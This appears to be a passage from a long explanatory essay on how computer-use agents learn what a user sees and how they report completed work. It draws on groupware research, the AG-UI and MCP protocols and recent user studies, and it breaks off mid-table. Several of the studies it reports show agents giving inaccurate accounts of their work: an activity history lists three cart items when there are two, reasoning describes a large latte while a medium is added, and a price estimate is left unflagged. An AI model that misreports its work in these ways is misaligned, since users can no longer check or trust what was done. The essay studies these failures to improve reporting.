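A check can show that the chart is missing without showing why. The cause may be many steps earlier, such as when the agent opened the wrong file. For *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 204 failed desktop runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5, and had people mark the step that first caused each failure. In 110 runs, the failure began when the agent planned badly or lost track of the task. Misread screens and misplaced clicks were less common causes.

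The researchers then built an automatic debugger. It chooses steps from an agent's run and checks the screenshots before and after each step against what the agent was trying to do. On 144 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best version identified both the exact step and the exact type of error in 19% of runs, compared with 11% for the same model without the debugger's tools. It came within two steps of the correct one in 48% of runs.

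Even an imperfect diagnosis was useful. An agent that restarted just before the marked error completed 14% of the failed tasks without advice, 30% with the debugger's advice, and 32% with the human diagnosis. A version that also had to find the restart point itself completed 28%. The instructions differed in format as well as content, so the diagnosis may not explain the whole gain. All the failed runs came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025.

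The debugger worked only on runs that the benchmark had already marked as failed. In ordinary use, the search has to start with either the agent's own check or a user saying "I don't see it yet."

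## How an agent learns what the user can see

An agent cannot test five of the nine explanations for "I don't see it yet" with its own checks. These five concern the user's copy, her access to the draft, her program, her window and her attention, so the agent needs evidence from her side to tell them apart.

### "What you see is what I see"

Designers of groupware, software that several people use together, met this problem in the 1980s. *WYSIWIS Revised* (Stefik, Bobrow and colleagues, 1987) describes tools for the Colab, a meeting room at Xerox PARC with a networked computer for each participant. The tools followed the principle "what you see is what I see", or WYSIWIS. In its strict form, every screen displays the same image and shows where everyone is pointing. Anyone who can see a chart therefore knows that the others can see it too.

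The strict version proved too rigid. Seeing everyone's pointers move across every screen distracted people, and anyone who wanted to look at something else had to compete with the group for the display. Stefik and colleagues relaxed the principle in four ways. People could have private windows, see changes at different times, share a view with only a subgroup, and arrange the same material differently. These changes each made the tools more flexible but weakened the assumption that everyone was looking at the same thing.

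People who no longer share exactly the same view need another way to keep track of each other. *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2002) uses "workspace awareness" for a person's current understanding of what others are doing in a shared work area. Part of it concerns where people are, which the paper separates into where someone is working, where they are looking, how much they can see and what they can reach. People around a table pick this up by watching each other's bodies, noticing objects change, and talking and gesturing.

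Groupware has to supply the same information by other means. A "radar view", for example, is a miniature of the whole document with a rectangle marking the part each person has on screen. In an earlier experiment by Gutwin and Greenberg, pairs finished some tasks faster when the miniature showed these rectangles and the partner's pointer.

A rectangle around page 14 would show an agent that the user can see the page, but she may still have overlooked a chart on it. *Grounding in Multi-modal Task-Oriented Collaboration* (1996) separates four levels: whether a partner can access something, has noticed it, has understood it and agrees with it. At each level, one can infer this, be told by the partner or ask. An agent's sources of evidence differ mainly in which of these levels they cover.

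### A shared screen

A live picture of the user's screen gives the agent the most information about what the user can see. With it, the agent could tell that a chart is missing, that a space is blank, or that the user is on the wrong page. In earlier experiments, such a view helped human partners most when the work changed quickly.

The picture of her screen does not show whether she is looking at the chart. If page 14 has no chart, the picture may not show why. It is also the least private method, because it can include her email and anything else she has open. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (van Dam, 2025) points out that assistants built on cloud models send such data to outside servers, whose operators may keep it. Sharing only the window with the report reduces the exposure. She has to do little beyond starting and stopping the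 sharing.

An agent can also have a picture and make poor use of it. For *(Computer) Vision in Action*, Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) filmed a blind woman, whom they call Laura, trying to find out whether liquid she had spilled on her bed from a water bottle had stained the blanket.

Laura first tried ChatGPT's voice mode, which received video from her phone's camera. She pointed the phone at part of the bed and asked what it could see. ChatGPT answered that the area looked clean and added, "i think you're good to go." Laura pushed some clothes aside, moved the phone, asked "what about here?" and held still for the next answer. She did this four times without finding the stain. ChatGPT never told her how to get a better picture.

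Laura then used Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people to sighted volunteers by video call. The volunteer, "Morgan", did not see a stain at first either, but she reacted as soon as Laura's hand appeared in the picture and asked her to back up a little. Morgan then had Laura touch the camera and put her hand on the bed directly beneath it, so that Laura could feel which part of the blanket Morgan was looking at. Morgan asked her to move the hand to the right and said "right there." Laura scratched the blanket at that point, and Morgan confirmed that there was a little spot.

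Morgan needed only one instruction to establish what the camera could see, whereas the pairs repairing bicycles had to keep asking. The instruction relied on Laura's sense of touch, which Morgan lacked.

Rudaz and colleagues attribute the difference to initiative. ChatGPT spoke only after Laura had spoken, so it could not speak up when something new came into the picture. It also could not change a sentence halfway through when the picture changed, as Morgan did.

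The comparison covers two conversations with one person. The order may also have mattered, since Laura had already cleared clothes from the bed when she called Morgan. Another voice agent might have given her camera instructions. The study is better evidence of what a good helper does with a shared view than of how often voice agents fail.

Rudaz and colleagues hesitate to recommend that agents copy everything Morgan did. An agent that comments on whatever it sees also decides what deserves attention, and blind people have fewer ways to check its descriptions. A modest version of what Morgan did would be enough for the chart. An agent that sees page 1 on the user's shared screen could ask her to scroll to page 14 instead of describing the chart again.

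### What the application can report

The program that displays the report already has the file's name, its version, the visible pages and whatever the user has selected, and it can send these to the agent as data. This is often more exact than a screenshot. In van Dam's example, a "Cancel" button might abandon a whole purchase or merely close a pop-up. An agent may be unable to tell which from a screenshot, but the application can specify it. A page number also reveals much less about the user than a screenshot of the page.

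The developer has to build this reporting into each application, and agents increasingly rely on common protocols for it. One is AG-UI, which its *Specification* describes as an open protocol that "standardizes how agents talk to user-facing applications". AG-UI's *State Management* describes a shared "state", a structured object that the agent and the application both hold, such as a plan, a form or a document in progress. The agent's side sends a full copy in a message called `STATE_SNAPSHOT` and later changes in messages called `STATE_DELTA`. Each `STATE_DELTA` lists operations such as "add", "remove" or "replace" and where in the object each one applies. Sending only the changes saves bandwidth when most of the object stays the same.

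The application sends the agent much less than it receives. According to AG-UI's *Run Input*, a draft of the protocol's version 1.0, the application sends exactly one message per exchange, at the start. This message contains the conversation so far and can include the current state and a list of "context" entries, each a description with a value. The application could use an entry to report that the user has page 1 on her screen. But if she scrolls to page 14 while the agent is working, the agent will not find out until the next exchange.

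An agent can also have the same state as the application without knowing what the user can see. Both copies of the object may contain the chart while the user's window shows another page. The application therefore has to report the visible region separately, and few developers will think to do this unless their product depends on it.

MCP Apps has a message better suited to this purpose. It extends the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. As Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* explains, a tool's server can supply a small interactive interface, such as a map or a document viewer, which the chat program displays inside the conversation. When the user does something in this interface, it can send the chat program an update for the model. If the report were open in such a viewer at page 1, the update might look like this:

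```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "ui/update-model-context",
  "params": {
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "---\nfile: quarterly-report-draft\nversion: 87\nvisible-page: 1\nselection: none\n---\n\nUser is viewing page 1 of 40."
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `method` line identifies the message as a context update. The text follows a format that Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns* recommends, with labelled values followed by a plain description. (Each `\n` is a line break.) The developer chooses what to include, and the protocol does not require a version or page number.

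Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiUpdateModelContextRequest* specifies that each update overwrites the one before and does not make the model respond. The chat program typically holds the latest update until the user sends her next message. *Anthropic's Lessons from Building MCP Apps*, the Agentic AI Foundation's summary of a talk by two Anthropic engineers, describes a PDF viewer that works this way, sending a screenshot and the page number whenever the user turns a page. She can flip through a hundred pages without using any tokens, and the model receives only the last page when she sends a message.

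This timing is ideal when the user has a complaint. If the user wrote "I don't see it yet", the agent would learn at the same time that the user is on page 1 of version 87. The timing is less useful at 10:02:15, when the agent is about to report that it has added the chart. At that point, the agent's latest update came with the user's last message, which may be several minutes old.

A selected sentence can be confidential, and the PDF viewer's screenshots reveal as much of the document as a shared window would. AG-UI's draft on *State* advises against putting secrets in the shared object, because that object is sent to the application and back on every run.

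### An acknowledgement from the user's program

A program can also confirm that it has received a change, for example with the message "version 87 loaded at 10:03:00". The user doesn't have to do anything, and the message reveals little about her except that she has the report open. But it shows only that the program has access to the change. The user may not see a chart that has loaded, because the program cannot draw it or because it is thirteen pages below the part she is reading.

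The application also has to send an acknowledgement. AG-UI's *Snapshots and Deltas*, another part of the draft, says that an application that cannot apply a change must keep its earlier value and issue a warning. From then on, the two copies may differ. The agent's side should send a fresh snapshot if it learns of the failure or cannot rule it out. But since the application sends only one message per exchange, the agent may not learn of the failure while it is still working.

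Like the bare "OK" after a click, an acknowledgement can confirm an early step without showing that the information reached the model. *MCP App updateModelContext silently dropped for live-rendered iframes (works after page refresh)*, a bug report from April 2026, describes ChatGPT confirming context updates that never reached the model. Another developer reported on OpenAI's forum that when people selected a word or phrase in a reading app and asked, "what does this mean?", the model had an old selection or none. In a third thread, *Ui/update-model-context Not Updating Model Context*, a developer wrote that an app could verify the update and its acknowledgement, but could not find out whether ChatGPT attached the information to the next message, except by asking the model. OpenAI may have fixed these faults since.

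The three automatic sources reveal different things about the five explanations that an agent cannot check from its own side:

| Why the user sees no chart | A live picture of her screen | A report of file, version and visible page | An acknowledgement that the new version has loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her copy is half a minute old | Page 14 without a chart | An old version number | Has not arrived |
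| She can open only the published version | Page 14 without a chart | The version from 09:30 | Does not arrive |
| Her program cannot draw the chart | A white space | Nothing unusual | Arrives |
| Her window is at page 1 | Page 1 | Page 1 | Arrives |
| She has not noticed the chart | The chart | Nothing unusual | Arrives |

No single column separates all five, but a picture and a version number together would. This suggests that an application should include the version number in whatever it shares.

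### What the user does next

The user's actions can show that she has noticed something. If she types a caption under the chart or changes the colour of its bars, she has almost certainly seen it. Such an action is a relevant next turn in Clark and Brennan's sense, made in the document instead of in conversation. It can also show how she understands the chart, for example if her caption is "Sales by month".

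Some actions are harder to interpret than others. A user who scrolls up and down page 14 may be reading it, or may be searching for a chart that isn't there. Inactivity is even harder to interpret, since she may have left her desk. Observing her takes no effort on her part, but it requires the application to log what she does, perhaps for hours. An employee might reasonably object to that even if she would happily answer one question about page 14.

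An agent can also ask the user to do something that will show what she can see. Telephone support works largely this way, and *$\tau^2$-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on it. In a typical task, a customer reports that mobile data has stopped working. The agent can look up the customer's account and change it, for instance by enabling roaming, but only the customer can read the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. The agent therefore has to get the customer to look, report back and change the right settings.

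Another language model, GPT-4.1, played the customer, with 15 tools for inspecting a simulated phone and 15 for changing it. Each of the 114 tasks combined two to nine separate faults. An agent succeeded only if the phone and the account ended up in the required condition, however good its explanations were.

Models from early 2025 solved fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt. GPT-4.1 solved 34%, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. To see how much of the difficulty came from having to work through another party, Barres and colleagues let the agent operate the phone itself. GPT-4.1's success rate then rose by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25. Some of this gain may have come from the written summary the agent also received, which described the problem and what would count as success. Communication was also not the only difficulty, since success was low on tasks that needed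 many actions even when the agent controlled everything.

Newer models score close to 100% on the test. OpenAI reported 96.7% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 98.7% for GPT-5.2 that December. Letting GPT-5.2 take over the phone could raise its score by at most 1.3 points, so the original drop has practically disappeared for the strongest models.

This is good evidence that models can now guide a cooperative partner through a series of checks. However, the simulated customer was easy to work with in some respects. Its tools returned clear results, and reviewers found that it made mistakes in only 8 of 50 conversations, 3 of them serious enough to prevent success. A real user may look at the wrong page and confidently report what it shows. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not explicitly model the difference in knowledge between an expert and a novice.

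The agent can guard against some of this by choosing its questions carefully. A user looking at a different chart can answer "yes" to "Do you see the chart?", but if the agent asks her to read out the title of the chart on page 14, her answer will probably expose the mistake.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent can ask the user directly about every level, including whether the chart is the one she wanted. The agent needs no access to her screen and learns only what she chooses to say. But questions take her time and interrupt her, so an agent should not ask after every click.

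Four quantities matter for the decision. Let $p$ be the chance of a view mismatch, $r$ the chance that the answer will reveal it if there is one, $L$ the cost of proceeding wrongly and $c$ the cost of the question. An agent that doesn't ask can expect to lose $pL$. An agent that asks pays $c$ for certain and still loses $L$ if there is a mismatch that the answer fails to reveal, for an expected total of $c + p(1-r)L$. Asking is cheaper when

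$$p \times r \times L > c$$

The formula leaves out any time needed to fix a mismatch after the answer has revealed it. That time should be subtracted from $L$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user is about to email the report to a client. If the chart is missing or wrong, she will spend 20 minutes (1,200 seconds) on apologies and corrections. Asking her a question first would take 30 seconds. The agent estimates a 20% chance that she can't see the chart and a 5% chance that she sees the wrong one.

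The agent considers asking, "Can you see the chart on page 14?" The question would reveal 90% of cases where the chart is not visible, but only 30% of cases where the user sees the wrong chart, because most people would say yes. Overall, it would reveal 78% of mismatches.

Suppose that, before the agent asks, her program acknowledges that it has drawn the chart inside the visible part of her window. This message is stronger than "version 87 loaded", and we assume for simplicity that it is always right. It rules out the 20%, so the 5% becomes 5% out of the remaining 80%, or 6.25%.

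| Situation | Question | $p$ | $r$ | Expected saving, $p \times r \times L$ | Worth 30 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the acknowledgement | "Can you see the chart on page 14?" | 25% | 78% | 234 seconds | Yes |
| After it | "Can you see the chart on page 14?" | 6.25% | 30% | 22.5 seconds | No |
| After it | "It shows sales by month. Is that what you wanted?" | 6.25% | 80% | 60 seconds | Yes |

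The acknowledgement makes the first question pointless, but it is still worth asking about the content. An agent that assumed the acknowledgement settled everything would miss the mismatch most likely to remain.

Under the grounding criterion, whether the agent should ask depends on the stakes as much as on the probabilities. If the user won't look at the draft until next week and a missing chart would delay her by one minute, the first question saves her under 12 seconds on average, so the agent should not ask it.

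The reasoning goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), in which Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, described LookOut, a program that read email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted its help and compared the expected value of acting, asking first and doing nothing. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was intermediate and acted when it was high. Tim Paek and Horvitz applied the same approach to conversation in *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding* (1999). They treated grounding as a series of decisions under uncertainty, in which a system weighs the harm of a misunderstanding against the burden of another question. The inequality above is a simplified case of their approach.

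The numbers are hard to find because nobody has measured how often users and agents have different views, and the rate surely varies between a shared online document and a file that people email around. An agent can start with rough guesses and adjust them. For example, if the acknowledgement usually comes within five seconds and none has come after 30, the agent should raise $p$ sharply.

### How a question changes what the user checks

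The only drawback the rule counts is the 30 seconds. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious one. In the study, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

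In the smart lock task, for example, installation had to happen within a week. The assistant asked whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves. In the faulty version, it respected the answer but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
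| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt that it understood them better, and they saw less need to double-check. They were also most careless about the topics it had asked about, accepting 60% of recommendations with a fault in one of those topics, compared with 43% of those with a fault elsewhere.

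The questions also worked as intended, since fewer people asked for changes to suit their preferences. People may have checked less because a question and answer feel like an agreement, or because a recommendation that reflects their own answer looks right. Zheng and colleagues cannot separate these explanations. The decisions had no real consequences, and people may check more carefully when they are spending their own money.

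The study's questions were about preferences, so the effect may be weaker for "Can you see the chart on page 14?" If it does carry over, a user who has just answered "yes" will be less likely to notice that the figures in the chart are wrong. The rule can include this as an extra cost, $s$:

$$p \times r \times L > c + s$$

If there is a 5% chance of another error worth 20 minutes, and the question makes her 13 percentage points less likely to catch it, as in the table, then $s$ is about 8 seconds, which would not change any of the three decisions about the chart. The effect would matter more for a contract or a tax return, where her own reading may be the last check before she signs.

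## How an agent reports what it did and what the user will see

An agent that decides not to ask a question still has to tell the user what it has done. People who drag a file into a folder themselves don't need to be told, because they can see the file arrive. Brennan attributes the success of icons and windows to this kind of evidence. The objects stay in view, each action is a small step that people can reverse, and its effect appears immediately. A user who hands the work to an agent loses most of this evidence, so the agent's report has to replace it.

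### Eight states of a request

In *Interaction and Feedback in a Spoken Language System* (1995), Brennan and Eric Hulteen proposed a way to decide what a system should let its user know. Their work dealt with programs that took spoken commands, which often misheard people at the time. Clark and Brennan's four states for a listener end with understanding. A program that carries out requests can also fail later, when it chooses an action or performs it, so Brennan and Hulteen distinguished eight states. The last column of the table applies them to a typed request for a sales chart.

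| State | What the system has done | Evidence the user could get |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not attending | It has not noticed the request | An "offline" label |
| 1. Attending | It has noticed that a request is coming in | A "message received" mark |
| 2. Hearing | It has picked up the words | Her own words, repeated |
| 3. Parsing | It has worked out how the words fit together | "You want a chart put into a report" |
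| 4. Interpreting | It has worked out what she means by them | "By 'the report' I understand quarterly-report-draft" |
| 5. Intending | It has chosen an action | "I'm going to insert a chart of sales by month on page 14" |
| 6. Acting | It is trying to carry out the action | "Inserting the chart…" |
| 7. Reporting | It has tried, and it gives the outcome | "The chart is on page 14" |

In Brennan and Hulteen's model, the grounding criterion determines which of the eight states a system should comment on, since commenting on all of them every time would be tedious for the user. The criterion rises with the risk of the action. The system can act and then give evidence of the result if a mistake would be harmless, but it should state its intention and wait for the user to accept it if a mistake would cause serious problems. Recent failures also raise the criterion, so after a misunderstanding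 the system should give more evidence about the earlier states. It can be brief again once the interaction is going well.

An agent can therefore insert a chart into a draft report and tell the user afterwards, but it should say what it intends to do before it emails the report to a client. If it edited a duplicate file by mistake yesterday, the error occurred in state 4, so today it should name the file before it starts.

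Evidence about a late state is usually evidence about the earlier ones too, since an agent can hardly produce the right chart without having read the request. But a vague message can be consistent with an earlier mistake. The agent would write "I've added the chart to the report" in state 7 even if it had picked the wrong file in state 4. A final message that names the file gives evidence about both states without an extra turn.

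Current models seldom have trouble with the words of a typed request, but users can still be unsure of simpler things, such as whether the agent is doing anything. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026), 14 employees of a large technology company designed and tried out agents for a coffee chain's website. Seven lost track of whether their agent was running, had met an error, had stopped or was waiting for them.

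### When nothing counts as an error

An agent that reports only errors can leave the user unaware of a mistake, because a system can give an error message only for a failure it detects. Don's system detected none when he overwrote his report with his budget, and he found out only later, when he looked for his files.

Brennan notes that people who have had this kind of mishap soon learn to list the contents of a directory after they copy, move or delete something. She describes this as grounding with "an uncooperative operating system". The system omits one line of output, so the user has to type another command every time.

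None of the nine explanations for the missing chart would produce an error message. Even the click that missed returned "OK". If an agent reports only errors, the user cannot tell whether its silence means that the chart is in place or that the agent has not noticed a problem.

Silence while the agent is still working causes a different uncertainty. Brennan points out that in conversation, a silent pause before an answer suggests that the speaker is having difficulty, and people say "um" or "uh" to signal that an answer is coming. Software uses hourglasses and progress bars for the same purpose. These give evidence only about state 6, so a full progress bar doesn't prove that the chart is in the right report.

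### What a checkable report contains

Bansal and colleagues list twelve challenges in communication between people and agents. In five of them, the agent has to convey what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether there were side effects, and whether it achieved the goal. In another three, the user has to convey her goal, her preferences, and what the agent should do differently next time. In the remaining four, which apply throughout, the agent has to help the user verify its behaviour, behave consistently, choose a suitable level of detail, and decide which past interactions matter.

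An agent can easily leave side effects out of an otherwise true report. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, an agent books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal. Reporting only "Your flight is booked" would be accurate but would omit the credit card, which the user most needs to know about.

For the chart, "Done" could become:

> I've added a chart of sales by month to page 14 of quarterly-report-draft, under the heading "Revenue". Nothing else in the file changed. I reopened the saved file at 10:02 and the chart was there. You should see three blue bars, for April to June. I can't see your screen, and your copy may take up to a minute to update.

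This message has six parts, and each gives the user something to compare with her own situation.

| Part | In the message | What it can bring to light |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | A chart of sales by month, and nothing else | The agent charted the wrong figures |
| Where | Page 14 of quarterly-report-draft | The agent edited a duplicate, she has only the published version, or her window is at page 1 |
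| How the agent knows | It reopened the saved file | The click missed, which the agent would have discovered before writing |
| When it looked | 10:02 | A colleague has restored an older version since |
| What she should see | Three blue bars | Her program leaves a white space, or she has overlooked the chart |
| What remains unverified | Her screen, and whether her copy is up to date | Her program has not fetched the change |

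Together, the six parts address all nine explanations, but the user still has to read the message and look. A link to the exact file is better than its name, because duplicates often have the same or nearly the same name. If she follows the link and finds the chart, she knows she had a different copy open.

An agent's report should match what the agent checked. If it has only sent a command to add a chart, it should not write that the chart is on the page. If the agent timed out while the program was still saving, an honest report would be: "I sent the command to add the chart, but the program was still saving when I stopped waiting. I don't know whether the chart is in the report. I haven't tried again." The last sentence matters because a user who assumes the agent gave up might add the chart herself and end up with two.

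A report should also mention any obstacle that the agent worked around, because the user may be unable to detect it. If the agent could not open the file with the June figures and estimated them from April and May, the chart would still have the three blue bars she expected. She would have no reason to doubt the third bar unless the agent told her about the file.

### Output that only the agent can see

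A report can also refer to something that never appeared on the user's screen. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to show her what changed in a file. The agent runs a command that lists the differences in forty lines of output, then writes, "As you can see, only the date format changed." Many programs collapse or omit such output, so she may see only that sentence. The agent can easily make this mistake because its tool output and its messages to the user are part of the same record, which may not show which parts she saw.

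In 2025, OpenAI published instructions for GPT-5-Codex, an earlier model for its coding agent. Under these instructions, the model must assume that the user does not see command output. If the user asks for it, the model should give the important details or summarise the key lines.

The same instructions discourage the model from reprinting large files it has written, on the grounds that the user works on the same computer and can open them. This assumption is sensible when the agent runs in the user's own terminal. If the agent runs on a remote machine, a message that gives only the file's location may be useless to the user.

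The Model Context Protocol approaches the problem from the side of the tool. A tool can label each piece of its output with the intended audience, which is "user", "assistant" (meaning the model) or both. It can also add a priority between 0 and 1. A tool that inserts charts might return this:

```json
{
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "inserted object chart-0417, version 87",
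      "annotations": { "audience": ["assistant"], "priority": 0.4 }
    },
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Chart of sales by month added to page 14.",
      "annotations": { "audience": ["user", "assistant"], "priority": 0.9 }
    }
  ]
}
```

A chat program could use these labels to display the second text and hide the object number. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle study, people had to work with identifiers such as "ID16" because GPT-4.1 repeated them from its code. An audience label would mark such an identifier for the model as something the user has probably never seen.

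The labels are optional and record only what the tool's developer intended. The chat program controls what is displayed, and the model can't tell from the labels whether the user saw anything. The safest practice is to write a report that makes sense to someone who has seen no other output. For example, "The total is 1,240" is safer than "the total is shown above" because the user may not see the table that contains the total.

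### When the longer form is too much

The full message about the chart is more than 60 words long, and a user who was looking at page 14 when the chart appeared needs none of it. For a user who will open the draft next week, "I've added the monthly sales chart to page 14 of the draft" is enough. If the agent has corrected forty spelling mistakes, one sentence with the number of corrections and a link to the list is enough.

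For *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people at a large technology company what they wanted an agent to tell them. The participants believed they were using an agent to book holiday homes or shop online, but a researcher in another room was controlling the mouse. Many did not want to follow the work in detail. One asked for an agent that would "just complete it" and come back. Another suggested showing very little by default and letting users open more detail when they wanted it.

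Participants did want to hear about decisions. One did not want to read that the agent was clicking the only button on a page, but wanted to know whenever it had to make a choice. Others wanted the agent to point out where it had departed from an agreed plan, either at the time or in the final summary. These are stated preferences from people who already knew something about agents, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether such summaries help users find mistakes.

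Too much reporting can hide an important fact as effectively as too little. In another of Bansal and colleagues' examples, an agent manages a user's social media accounts and sends notifications all day about drafts, schedules and statistics. The user overlooks the one that mentions a rescheduled post. The post then appears during a sensitive event in the industry and causes a backlash.

How long a report should be also depends on what the user can already see. In 2025, Google's published instructions for its coding agent Gemini CLI ruled out summarizing a change unless the user asked. This is reasonable if the program displays every edit for approval, because the user has already seen the change. Under the same rule, the user of a remote agent would see neither the edits nor a summary of them.

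When little depends on the result of a check, an agent can shorten its report by first cutting when and how it checked, or by moving those details behind a link. Even a one-sentence report should include anything the agent could not do, anything it decided for the user and anything the user cannot undo.

### A medium latte and four croissants

Many agents display a running log of their actions, but a careful final report is still important because logs can be wrong and people miss things in them.

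In Liang and colleagues' study, each participant had 30 minutes to design an agent for ordering coffee and could choose how much it displayed. One participant asked the agent to put a large latte in the cart. It added a medium latte, but the reasoning it displayed described a large one. The displayed reasoning was a running commentary, not a completion report, but a report based on it would probably have repeated the error.

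One participant had turned off the previews that highlighted each action on the page before the agent performed it, and did not notice when the agent added four croissants. Another expected one item at the checkout and found four. In all, seven participants missed quick or subtle actions and could not accurately recall what the agent had done.

Showing users more information could also cause problems. One participant first set the agent to display as much as possible and got "way too much text". People had to follow the web page and the chat at the same time, and several repeatedly paused the agent to catch up. Liang and colleagues were studying how people design agents, so these cases show how users lose track, but not how often they do.

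Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found a similar mismatch in Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent. Its activity history lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions. Users can click an action to open the matching screenshot. In the first of three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, one participant ordered pizza with two side dishes. The history listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

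The other tasks went worse. Participants had to collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Working with the agent, they got the recipes wrong in five of ten attempts and the savings wrong in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. A report should list such an estimate as unverified rather than leave the user to look for it in a long history of actions.

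### Reports for people who cannot see the screen

A log with screenshots helps even less if the user is blind. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people a browser agent based on GPT-4 to use for everyday tasks for a week. The agent marked 484 tasks as completed, of which 189 (39%) were correct.

Of the other 295 tasks, 113 were plain failures in which the agent had not done what the user asked. In the remaining 182, the request had left something open, such as the travel date or which of several equally cheap drinks to buy, and the agent had gone ahead without asking. According to the interviews, participants had not realised in 95% of these situations that other valid options existed. A sighted user might have noticed the other drinks on the page. These participants often had only the word "completed" as evidence, and they asked for spoken or written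 cues during a task and an explicit confirmation at the end.

Peng and colleagues then built an agent, Morae, that pauses when the user has a choice to make. It also plays different sounds for clicking, typing, needing an answer and finishing an action successfully. A second model checks the result from the screen if the user asks. Ten other blind or low-vision people compared Morae with the agent from the first study, TaxyAI, and with OpenAI's Operator.

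| Measure | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of results, self-rated from 1 to 7 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Average number of tasks completed successfully | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Mean time per task | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |

Operator was capable for its time, but it showed its work as a stream of images from a remote browser, which the participants' screen readers could not read. One participant was often unsure whether a requested change had taken effect. Morae took longer, mainly because it stopped to offer choices. The study cannot separate the effect of these pauses from that of the sounds and confirmations, and users who feel aware of what an agent is doing can still be wrong about the result.

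When an agent adds a chart to a blind user's report, telling her "You should see three blue bars" doesn't help. A more useful message describes what her screen reader will announce, such as "Under the heading 'Revenue' there is now an image labelled 'Sales by month, April to June'". The agent can also check this description against the chart, which may have no label.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

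Better presentation might help users catch an agent's mistakes. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three alternatives to the long activity history: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The ranking is uncertain because each design came with different tasks.

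People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps is weak evidence of a correct result. An agent can open the report, turn to page 14 and insert a chart, but still use last year's figures.

In the third study, the researchers added a specification to Magentic-UI's history and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the results in each set were wrong. The counts of wrong results in the table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

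| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong results that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Mean time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence after missing one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants missed 11 wrong results with each display, so the new one did not help them catch more mistakes. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct results that participants had rejected with the original display. They caught mistakes about 40 seconds faster with the new display, although with so few people this could be chance. When they missed a mistake with the new display, they were more confident that the wrong result was right.

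How the researchers prepared the new display may partly explain this. They wrote the checklists by hand but followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly considered a requirement met, the item got a green check mark. One participant said the marks made the system look completely certain. Participants also had a soft limit of five minutes per task and could search the web themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays' effects.

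A neat checklist of the agent's beliefs can therefore make a mistake more convincing. So can the six-part message about the chart, if the agent fills it in from memory. A link that opens page 14 gives the user better evidence than a check mark beside "chart added", because the user can see whether the chart is there.

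## What to do when the user says "I don't see it yet"

### What the sentence reports

A user may reply "I don't see it yet" even to a careful completion report. She is describing her view by saying that she has looked at something and has not found the chart in it. "You didn't add it" or "The report has no chart" would instead be claims about the stored file.

When the user says "it", she assumes there is a chart, and "yet" implies that she expects it to appear. So she seems to believe the agent, at least for now.

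Her message is still some evidence that the action failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent tells 100 users it has added a chart. Ninety see it immediately, seven don't see it even though it is there, and three don't see it because the agent failed to add it. A user who says "I don't see it yet" is one of the last ten, so the chance of failure has risen from 3% to 30%, but the chart is still probably in the file. If reopening every saved file before reporting cuts failures to 1 in 200, the chance of failure after the message is only about 7%.

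### Who starts a repair and who completes it

Conversation analysts have studied how people deal with such moments, a process they call repair. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) explains that a repair has three parts: the trouble source, a signal that something is wrong, and the solution. Either party can give the signal and either can supply the solution, so there are four types of repair.

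| Who starts the repair | Who completes it | Example, if the trouble source is the agent's phrase "the report" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent | The agent adds, "Sorry, I mean the draft" |
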